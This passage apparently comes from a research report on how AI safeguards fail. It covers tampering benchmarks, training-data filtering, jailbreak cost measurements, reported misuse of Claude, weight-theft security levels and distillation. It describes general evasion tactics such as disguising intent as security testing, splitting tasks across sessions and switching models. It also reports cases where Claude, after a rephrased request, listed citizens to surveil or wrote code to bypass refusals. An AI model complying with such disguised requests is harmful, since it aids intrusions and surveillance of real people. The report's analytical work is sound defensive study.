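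A developer who tests only the intact model could therefore see the same low score in each generation while the model without its safeguards becomes more dangerous. Few developers seem to test for this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported retraining it to be harmful before release to see what it could do.

### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

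Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because researchers had tested defences against tampering in such different ways that nobody could compare the results. They used it on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters and tampered with each in nine ways. Two imitate an owner who retrains a model for an innocent purpose, six retrain it to be harmful, and one interferes with its internal workings while it runs. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and method and kept the most harmful result.

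An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. The researchers measured how much ability the models retained with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. They counted a result only if the model's score on that test fell by no more than a tenth, because tampering can produce a model that complies with every request but is of little use. When they dropped this rule, one model's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

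Every model had a worst-case harm score above 0.74. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special defences scored between 0.86 and 0.90. In preliminary tests with fewer methods, a 32-billion-parameter model reached 0.88 and a 70-billion-parameter model 0.93, so the larger models were no safer. Even the innocent retraining made models more harmful, so a company could weaken a model's safeguards by accident and then publish the result.

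Five of the 21 were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. Tampering raised the ordinary version's score to 0.88. The most successful defence, TAR, held the score to 0.76, but TAR itself cut the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from about 45% to 18%, so few people would choose to use the model. A defence called CRL kept the model's general ability, but its worst-case score was 0.87, almost the same as with no defence.

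The researchers then applied seven published defences to three models. Two of the defences reduced the Llama models' accuracy to between 7% and 9%, no better than guessing on a test where most questions offer ten answers. The tampered models still had an average harm score of at least 0.70.

Some defences helped against weaker tampering. Hossain and colleagues tried a short retraining run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. Booster, a defence they had tuned for this test, reduced one model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength retraining, none of the tuned defences kept the score below 0.82. The defences may be useful against accidents, but they would not stop someone deliberately trying to remove a model's safeguards.

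The automated judge rates how convincing an answer is, and a small model can give a convincing answer that is wrong. TamperBench is therefore better evidence that tampering removes refusals than that the resulting advice would work. Its results agree with those of other outside testers, who have often undone defences using methods that needed fewer resources, or much less retraining, than the designers had planned for.

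### Leaving the knowledge out

The most promising defence, which TamperBench did not cover, is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers at EleutherAI (a non-profit laboratory), AISI and the University of Oxford. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on an ordinary collection of text and the others on filtered versions of it.

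The filter had two stages:

1. A simple program compared each document with a list of terms that are common in writing about dangerous biology. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed.
2. A small language model read the rest and judged from their meaning whether they were dangerous or ordinary biology.

The whole filtering process took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The researchers preferred deleting too much to deleting too little. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed everything the first had flagged, including many harmless documents. The filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on 53 subjects outside biology and on tests of reading and common sense.

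The researchers tested the filtered models with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, but found that always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a format that kept the models from comparing answers, on which the filtered models did no better than chance.

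The researchers then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed by training them on 24,453 documents about those subjects. They went through the documents twice, for a total of about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted through all 10,000 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. The researchers also retrained models on Wikipedia articles, as an innocent user might. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest earlier defences, which uses late training to scramble a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. The Wikipedia training quickly undid circuit breaking but restored none of the knowledge removed by filtering.

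The ten thousand steps of retraining took only about 17 hours on two accelerators, which would cost about $100 at $3 per accelerator per hour. They used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. Anyone who can afford that could probably afford ten times as much. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges this and places more weight on the difficulty of getting the text. The makers of the test and its accompanying documents reported spending more than $200,000, even though their material was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous text. Dangerous material would probably be harder to collect, though nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

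The clearest weakness of filtering is that someone can give the model the missing knowledge. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked the models each question with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary. A model connected to a search engine could find such papers itself.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using summaries supplied to it. But none of the defences, alone or together, withstood retraining combined with supplied summaries.

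How much this weakness matters depends on the user. *Deep Ignorance* argues that someone who can give a model the right paper could also read it, so the model adds little. The argument is persuasive if the user is a trained biologist, but less so for a novice, who may need the paper explained. A novice may also not know which paper to look for, and a filtered model might not know either. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than non-experts do. They suspect the same is true of models, but they knew of no direct test on large ones.

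These results also may not apply to the largest models. The experimental models were small, less capable than other open models of their size, and tested only with questions that have a fixed answer. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, though they suspect results depend heavily on how developers filter. They leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering, and whether a model could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

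The researchers tried to improve on filtering by rewriting the dangerous documents to contain false information and training models on them. They expected this to make the true facts harder to restore, but it gave no clear benefit over filtering and often increased the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to help them guess.

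### Whether filtering could work for hacking

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works for precise scientific facts because they come from a small share of the training text, so a developer can find and remove the documents that teach them. It suggests that filtering does not work for general tendencies, such as producing abusive language or going along with harmful requests, because these do not depend on particular facts. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak.

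Hacking depends on both facts and general skill. The facts, such as descriptions of particular flaws and attack tools, appear in documents that a developer could identify. But finding a new flaw mostly means reading a program closely and working out what it will do with input its author did not expect. Good programmers do the same when they look for bugs, and a model learns this skill from ordinary code and discussions of it. A model trained without any of that text could not program.

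Moonshot's filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro fits this explanation. It scored about 90% as high as the unfiltered model on the company's own hacking test, while the filtered biology models did no better than chance on their hardest test. The tests are very different, so the comparison is loose, and Moonshot's figures do not show how much retraining would close the gap.

The cost of good training data may also be a weaker safeguard in computer security than in biology. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the Chinese developer Z.ai improved its GLM-5.3 model by letting it practise security tasks in controlled environments. A computer can often mark such exercises automatically, because an attack on a practice program either works or fails. Someone who wanted to restore a filtered model's hacking ability could therefore do much of the training with automatically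 marked exercises, without paying experts to write lessons. They would still need suitable exercises, computing power and the skill to run the training.

A developer can leave out this kind of practice, which would probably make a model worse at attacks but also worse at finding flaws for defenders. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a tool for defence and delayed publishing its weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The company acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after publication.

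### What government testers found

An attacker may not need to remove a model's safeguards to get help with hacking. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. It still refused most of them when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when testers, without stating a malicious purpose, gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on known flaws in a web browser's software.

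GLM-5.2's refusals therefore seem to depend on how users describe their requests, and criminals can leave out their reasons. Security staff also build attacks to check whether a flaw is serious, so a model that refused all such requests would be much less useful to them.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. Public jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. The test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right.

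CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because the testers used only prompts. They did not test a version with its refusals removed.

Tests of other models gave similar results. UK AISI found that safeguards hardly interfered with its hacking tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied after a small number of retries. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build attacks or carry out offensive operations.

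Kimi K3 also completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had nobody defending it, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built in for the attacker to find. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if given a way into the network.

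### The attack on Taiwan's government

An attack in early July 2026 may show what open-source tools can already do outside a laboratory. On 12 August the Israeli security company Dream published an account of AI agents that had broken into the systems of an Asian government, which the *Financial Times* identified as Taiwan's. Dream recovered about 1,400 of the attackers' working files, according to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government*. The attack came in 12 waves over roughly four days, with up to eight agents working at once, each with a different target or technique.

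The AI agents took over at least 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records, according to *Financial Times* figures cited in Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The attackers then targeted Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies.

The day after Dream's announcement, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that overseas hackers had used AI agents against government bodies in July. The details are harder for outsiders to verify. *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026) reports that Dream declined to share its data with Reuters or name the government concerned. Dream's account may be accurate, but the company sells security products and so has a commercial interest in alarming findings.

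The ministry's statement described a mixture of manual work and help from agents, which also conflicts with the claim of full autonomy in SecureWorld's headline. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Reuters that a capable person must have chosen the target and set the objective. The attackers' identity is uncertain. Dream named no group, but its researchers found internal messages in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, which they thought pointed to operators with links to the country.

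The case is weaker evidence about open-weight models than it first appears, because neither Blanchard and Satter nor Focus Taiwan names the model involved. The attack's known open-source parts, Hermes and OpenClaw, are agent platforms, which let a language model use tools and carry out a series of steps. They can work with a model on the attacker's own machine or with a hosted one. If the attackers used an open-weight model, its safeguards failed or somebody had removed them. If they used a hosted model, its provider failed to stop them over several days or stopped them too late.

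### What would count as a durable safeguard

Casper and colleagues think it is still unclear whether developers can make open weights resistant enough to meaningfully hinder misuse. Even a defence that survives thousands of training steps may delay an attacker by only minutes and add only tens of dollars in computing costs. A convincing test would therefore measure the attacker's total cost, including data and expert labour, instead of stopping at a fixed number of steps.

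The testers should be independent of the safeguard's designers and free to choose their own methods, including combining retraining with search tools and supplied documents, which defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. The model should be close in ability to the best open-weight models of the day and still be good at ordinary work. If the safeguard is meant to prevent hacking, for example, the model should still be able to find and repair faults in its users' own software.

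It would be useful to compare the effort needed to restore an ability to a safeguarded model with the effort needed to teach it to a similar model that had never learned it. If restoring the ability takes about as much effort, the safeguard is as effective as never having taught the model the ability, which is the most that any change to the weights can achieve.

Suppose an unprotected model completes 80% of a set of realistic dangerous tasks, and the protected version completes 20%. If specialists spend six months and $500,000 on the protected model and raise its score only to 25%, the safeguard is probably strong enough to stop everyone except states and the richest criminal groups. If they raise the score to 75% in a weekend for $500, the safeguard would stop hardly anyone.

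Intermediate results would be harder to judge. A safeguard that costs $50,000 to remove would stop amateurs only until someone paid to remove it and shared the altered model. It would also achieve little if people could already download an equally capable model without it.

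## Whether hosted models can resist determined attackers

Hosting a model lets its developer keep the filters and monitoring that would be lost if the model were released. Skilled testers still get past these safeguards, but doing so now takes much more work on some models.

### Broken every time, but more slowly

The UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of AI systems released up to October 2025 and found a universal jailbreak in every one. With these jailbreaks, its testers got forbidden answers that were almost as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards.

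That result, which people often cite to show that safeguards fail, doesn't reflect how hard the testers had to work. The institute looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the expert had to invent a new attack. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

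This comparison covers one pair of models in one of the areas that developers defend most heavily, so it doesn't establish a general rate of improvement. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) described a model that took his team about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Recent models from different developers took from 30 minutes to five hours. A person who posts online that a model broke in minutes and a developer who reports that it resists strongly may therefore both be right.

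Davies credits the improvement to targeted work by developers, not to models becoming more intelligent. In a public competition that the institute ran with the security company Gray Swan, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance to attack. A more capable model can even be easier to break, because it may be able to interpret a language or code that a weaker filter cannot. The theorems on filters with less computing power than the model predict the same weakness.

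Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a novice but not for an organisation. At an assumed $200 an hour, it would cost $1,400, well within the $10,000 budget that the RAND researchers assign to a lone professional. Davies also noted that his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, and he thought the field was still "a long way from cracking it".

### What FAR.AI's prices measure

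How long an attack takes depends on the attacker, so FAR.AI, a research non-profit, tried to measure resistance in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading hosted models with the same attacks. They collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had assembled.

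The tests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and hacking. In each domain, a combination went through up to three rounds:

1. The researchers tried it on eight harmful requests and dropped it unless it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests, with the same pass mark.
3. They tried the remaining ones on the domain's full set of 72 requests, and called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75%.

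| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000, if one exists |

The average is the total bill divided by the number of universal jailbreaks, so the $58 for Grok 4.5 comes from spending roughly $3,700 to find 63. A real attacker may need only one. For that case, Timm and colleagues used a second measure, which is approximately

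price per attempt × attacks tried before one works × attempts per attack

They also adjusted for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one trick expose a model less than ten different tricks do. On this measure, a universal jailbreak cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Those ranges leave out biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. Expert-built attacks also found none in biology for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to extract harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Even the two weaker models seem best protected in biology, as the UK institute's findings would suggest.

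The researchers had no successful attacks on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol to work from, so they calculated a minimum cost for finding one. If three in every thousand random attacks worked, someone who tried 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of failing every time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). After 1,000 failures, a tester can be 95% confident that fewer than three in a thousand work, and that an attacker choosing at random would need more than 330 tries on average. Timm and colleagues put the cost of such a search at just over $14,000.

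The minimum therefore depends partly on how many attacks FAR.AI tried. If it had tried 10,000 random attacks without success, the minimum would have been about ten times higher for the same models. The true price could be $15,000 or many millions.

Testing with a fixed set of attacks also doesn't measure what someone could achieve by learning from each response and adjusting the next attempt. Timm and colleagues left out such methods because of their cost, but note that these methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models. They excluded, for example, an automated attack that the UK institute's researchers published in February 2026. It produced universal jailbreaks against some of the strongest filters in commercial use.

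Some of the other simplifications make models look easier to jailbreak than they are. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and it leaves out the cost of accounts lost to bans. Nobody checked whether the answers were correct. But the automated judge missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks in a human-labelled sample, so the researchers may have undercounted them.

The ranking is more reliable than the prices. It stayed the same when Timm and colleagues changed their assumptions. A separate index, described in F5's *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026), also had Fable 5 at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. But rankings can change within months. A later edition of the same index, F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, has a newer Grok model in third place.

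### Filters, monitoring and repair

Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards they tested came from more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its trained filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed several layers with ChatGPT Agent two months later.

A trained filter learns from examples to tell dangerous exchanges from harmless ones. Timm and colleagues recommend two checks besides filters on requests and answers. A developer can monitor the model's intermediate reasoning, where a dangerous answer may be plain even if the user has asked the model to encode its final answer. The developer can also measure activity inside the model as it writes, which is often harder to disguise than text.

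Filters that check one exchange at a time miss misuse when each exchange looks innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps. In two weeks, these characters talked with at least 25,000 users, who paid to keep chatting with what the apps advertised as real people. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, and the fraud was visible only across the whole operation.

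When testers or investigators find a jailbreak, the developer can retrain its filters and protect every user at once. Davies's team has reported attacks to OpenAI and Anthropic and helped defend against them. After the US government acted over a Fable 5 jailbreak in June 2026, Anthropic added a filter for requests to find software flaws or write attack code. According to F5's *Adversarial Tales*, Anthropic reports that the filter blocks that jailbreak technique in more than 99% of tests.

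Each of these measures makes the others more effective. Suppose an offender needs 40 hours of a model's help, and the developer finds and blocks each jailbreak after five hours of use. The offender will need eight jailbreaks. If each takes 10 minutes to find, searching for them adds only 80 minutes to the project. If each takes seven hours, it adds 56 hours of expert work, and every search gives the developer's staff another chance to notice the account.

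Filters meant to block misuse also affect legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that the new Fable 5 filter catches some ordinary programming requests, which it passes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Even an accurate filter raises many false alarms, because so few requests are harmful. Suppose 100 requests in 10 million are dangerous, and a filter flags 99% of those and 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 99 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 99 of every 100 alarms will be false. Passing flagged requests to a weaker model harms legitimate users less than refusing the requests, but it still denies some people the model they paid for.

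Developers choose how much of this burden to impose. In biology, Anthropic restricts a wide range of dual-use research on Fable 5 as a precaution, but its filter is narrower for work on toxins that don't spread from person to person. In two cases, researchers on state-supported programmes were able to use Claude to study or redesign toxins, largely without interruption. Anthropic says it intended this, because the filter is meant to keep novices from making known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. A filter strict enough to stop the two researchers would also have blocked people developing painkillers from venom, the stated aim of one of the projects.

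### Whom Anthropic caught

The best-known case of actual misuse became public in November 2025. Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that it had detected suspicious activity in mid-September. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to target about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

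Attackers convinced Claude that they were a security firm carrying out defensive tests, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Claude then performed 80 to 90% of the operation by itself. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic banned the accounts and added measures to detect similar attacks.

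The company's September 2026 report covers misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These are six of the cases, with the offenders as Anthropic describes them:

| Who | What they attempted | How far they got |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | Spying on Ukrainian and European governments, armed forces and drone makers | Targeted more than 20 organisations; copied email from at least eight |
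| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data theft and extortion | Took more than a terabyte from one technology company, and data belonging to about 200 customers of another |
| A single French-speaking activist | Break-ins at European political parties, media and think tanks | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Espionage and a search for unknown software flaws | Targeted about 50 organisations; broke into several, including an education company and a retailer |
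| Weapons engineers in northern Yemen | Guidance software for rockets and missiles | Test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success |
| A virologist in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude | Planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals | Early plans, with mostly clerical help from Claude |

Anthropic doesn't identify the virologist or claim that the scientists in its biology cases meant harm. It included the cases because the same research could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

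Several of the offenders got past Claude's refusals without an elaborate jailbreak. The Yemeni engineers hid the purpose of their software and divided the work among many sessions, and Claude blocked many of their requests but not all. Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance software, but its safeguards worked less reliably when the developer split the job into smaller tasks that looked like ordinary web development. Brown and colleagues measured the same weakness with their multiple-choice biology questions.

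Anthropic found the cases in different ways. One biology investigation began in May 2026, when a filter blocked a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Staff investigated further because the work was to take place at a military institute. Outside researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, alerted the company to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. For the weapons cases, it says only that it found them through internal investigations.

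Detection often came after much of the damage. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Activity on a stolen key appears to come from its rightful owner, so identity checks on new customers don't help. Some ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

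Bans also had limited effect on offenders who could continue by other means. The operator of the platform behind the chikungunya application regained access to Claude within days. A consultant in Mali had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on local models, so closing the account stopped further development but not the surveillance. The Yemeni engineers had likewise built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

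### What the company's reports leave out

A developer can report only the misuse it finds, so readers can't tell from a list of 50 detected operations whether there were 60 in total or 6,000. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like. Some customers' data is also harder to examine. The chikungunya platform, for example, reached Claude partly through a service that kept no record of what users wrote.

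Anthropic reports that it found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos-class models, apart from one case of distillation. That agrees with FAR.AI's results, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Fable 5 launched only in June 2026, late in the period the report covers, and was unavailable for part of the time after that. Access to Mythos models is restricted, so far fewer people could misuse them. An offender skilled enough to defeat Fable 5's filters might also be better at avoiding detection.

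The company has a stake in how it presents these cases. Reports of foreign spies and dishonest competitors support its case for action against distillation, and the finding about Fable 5 makes its newest safeguards look good. But the report also includes much that embarrasses the company. In one case, Claude refused to write a surveillance report for a Chinese security body, but when the user rephrased the request, it produced a list of ten citizens to target. In another, it helped with similar work over many sessions without any intervention. A company interested only in promoting its product would probably have left those cases out.

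Outsiders can check a few details. Microsoft published its own account of one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026, and researchers on the Wagner Group confirmed who ran the propaganda network. Anthropic's estimates of how much Claude helped are much harder to check, since nobody knows what the offenders would have managed without it. The attacks used familiar methods, such as stealing passwords and exploiting unpatched software, but Anthropic claims that AI let a few people do what used to require a team.

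### Where blocked offenders go

An expert tester picks a model and keeps attacking it until its safeguards fail. Most of the offenders Anthropic caught didn't need to do this, because they asked for things that have legitimate uses. FAR.AI deliberately left such requests out of its tests. Half of its questions asked for technical details with little or no innocent use, and the other half made the harmful purpose obvious. Its testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8, even for hacking, yet Anthropic caught hackers using its Opus models, which may have included older ones. A model can be very hard to jailbreak and still help a criminal who describes the work as a security test.

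Offenders who met strong safeguards tended to move to another model. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models, because filters on the more capable ones blocked this kind of work. Z.ai's researchers tried to extract hacking ability from Fable 5 to improve their own GLM-5.3. When the safeguards spoiled the results, they switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic says they did so expressly because they thought the safeguards on those models were weaker.

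The operators of the chikungunya platform automated switching between models. At first, the platform sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the developers sent biology questions to more permissive models from the start and wrote a test that failed if a prohibited question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had described to it as a fix for excessive refusals.

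Moving an offender to a weaker model can still reduce the harm. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 gave the bird flu researcher much less help than its better models would have. But some models with weak safeguards are highly capable. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the flagship models of large developers when FAR.AI tested them. Someone who can get the same help from any of the four models will pay about $58, so raising the price for Fable 5 from $14,000 to $140,000 wouldn't affect them. Fable 5's safeguards therefore protect only against misuse of capabilities that poorly protected models, including open-weight ones, lack.

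Offenders who need the best model sometimes behave like expert testers. One rival laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its hidden reasoning, then used the few techniques that worked in a much larger campaign. A Russian-speaking criminal who wanted a version of Claude that Anthropic hadn't yet released attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal stole working API keys from an AI company, but tried more than a dozen routes to the unreleased model and all of them failed.

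## How long a capability can be kept from others

The developer of the most capable model can expect to lose its lead even if nobody steals the model, because rivals can train on its answers or develop the same abilities themselves. Theft could end the lead overnight, while these slower routes seem to take months. Government testers have started to measure how many.

### Stealing the weights

For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 security and AI experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including exploiting a flaw in outdated software, bribing an employee and breaking into the building with weapons. The study described five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each grade of attacker that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later used in their study of know-how. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

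| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, basic access controls and staff training |
| SL2 | Most professionals working opportunistically | Storing weights only on servers, monitoring copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights with less risk of copying, two independent layers of security |
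| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Cutting stored weights off from outside networks, eight independent layers |

From SL3 upwards, a developer has to assume that an attacker already has some access, perhaps as an employee or through a flaw nobody else knows about. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. It would need equipment that nobody had developed, and probably help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to detail the requirements, but its publication doesn't mean that any developer meets them.

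RAND's experts largely agreed about the lower security levels and disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. They also argued over whether to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The case for a limit is that weights are far larger than the text a model normally sends out. At 1 megabyte a second, a 1.4-terabyte file, about the size of Kimi K3, would take 16 days to copy out, giving staff time to notice the theft. But a service sending 50 tokens a second to each of 100,000 users, at about 4 bytes per token, would need a limit of at least 20 megabytes a second, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would have the file in about 19 hours.

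Developers rarely say where they stand on RAND's scale. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it had begun limiting the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights, and that its new security measures were aimed mainly at non-state attackers. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, estimated that most leading laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. If that is right, most leading laboratories can probably stop opportunistic attackers but not a state intelligence service that makes stealing their model a priority.

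RAND counted one clear case in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time, Meta's LLaMA in 2023. It counted a model from the French developer Mistral, leaked in January 2024, as arguably a second. Neither leak required a break-in. Meta had given LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Developers who let other organisations hold their weights therefore depend on those organisations' security as well as their own.

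No theft of a leading hosted model had been confirmed up to December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. A state that secretly stole a model would no longer have to wait for the capability, but criminals would still have to wait for somebody to publish an equivalent.

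### Learning from a model's answers

Distillation trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which contain much of the skill that the stronger model's developer paid to create. A language model learns by predicting each token of a text and adjusting its weights to make the actual token more probable. If the text is a stronger model's solution to a programming problem, the weaker model becomes more likely to take the same steps. After enough examples, it begins to solve new problems with the same methods, such as breaking a task into parts or testing a fix before moving on.

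A developer can also improve a model by letting it attempt problems and rewarding its successes, but this is slow when successes are rare. If the model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts, the developer needs 1,000 attempts on average to get each correct example, but only two if the examples come from a stronger model that succeeds half the time.

In February 2026 Anthropic broke down its accusation against three Chinese developers by company:

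| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Programming, and using software tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis, interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers, politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |

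According to Anthropic, DeepSeek collected answers from Claude and had it grade responses, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer.

The 16 million exchanges were spread over about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account, which an ordinary business might make. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and tens of thousands of similar requests. Resellers made this harder by mixing the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

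None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation. Anthropic acknowledges that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but it accuses competitors of using false accounts to evade its terms and its ban on commercial access from China. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the dispute is over where "industry standard practice" begins.

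It is much less clear how far distillation explains the progress of Chinese models. Anthropic claims that their rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* is sympathetic to restrictions on China but concedes that nobody knows what share of Kimi K3's abilities came from distillation rather than its developers' ingenuity. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, together they would contain 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of a training collection of 15 trillion. A small amount of well-chosen material can still make a large difference late in training, but only to a model that is already good. DeepSeek's share, about 1% of the exchanges, seems too small to explain much of what its models can do.

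Distillation also can't begin until the imitator has access. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Withholding a model from the public therefore delays distillation as well as misuse. Developers also try to hide a model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful for training an imitator. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that in October 2026 the security company Xint described a flaw in how OpenAI handled that reasoning, which could have made distillation cheaper.

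### Measuring the lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a hosted model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. It reflects everything rivals do to catch up, including distillation, their own research and learning from other laboratories' staff.

AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind hosted models in hacking by finding the hosted models whose results an open-weight model matched, then counting the months between their releases. Its July 2026 study used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw or breaking a code. The easiest 18 were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight were for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model attempted each task five times. AISI also ran each model ten times through simulated attacks on whole networks.

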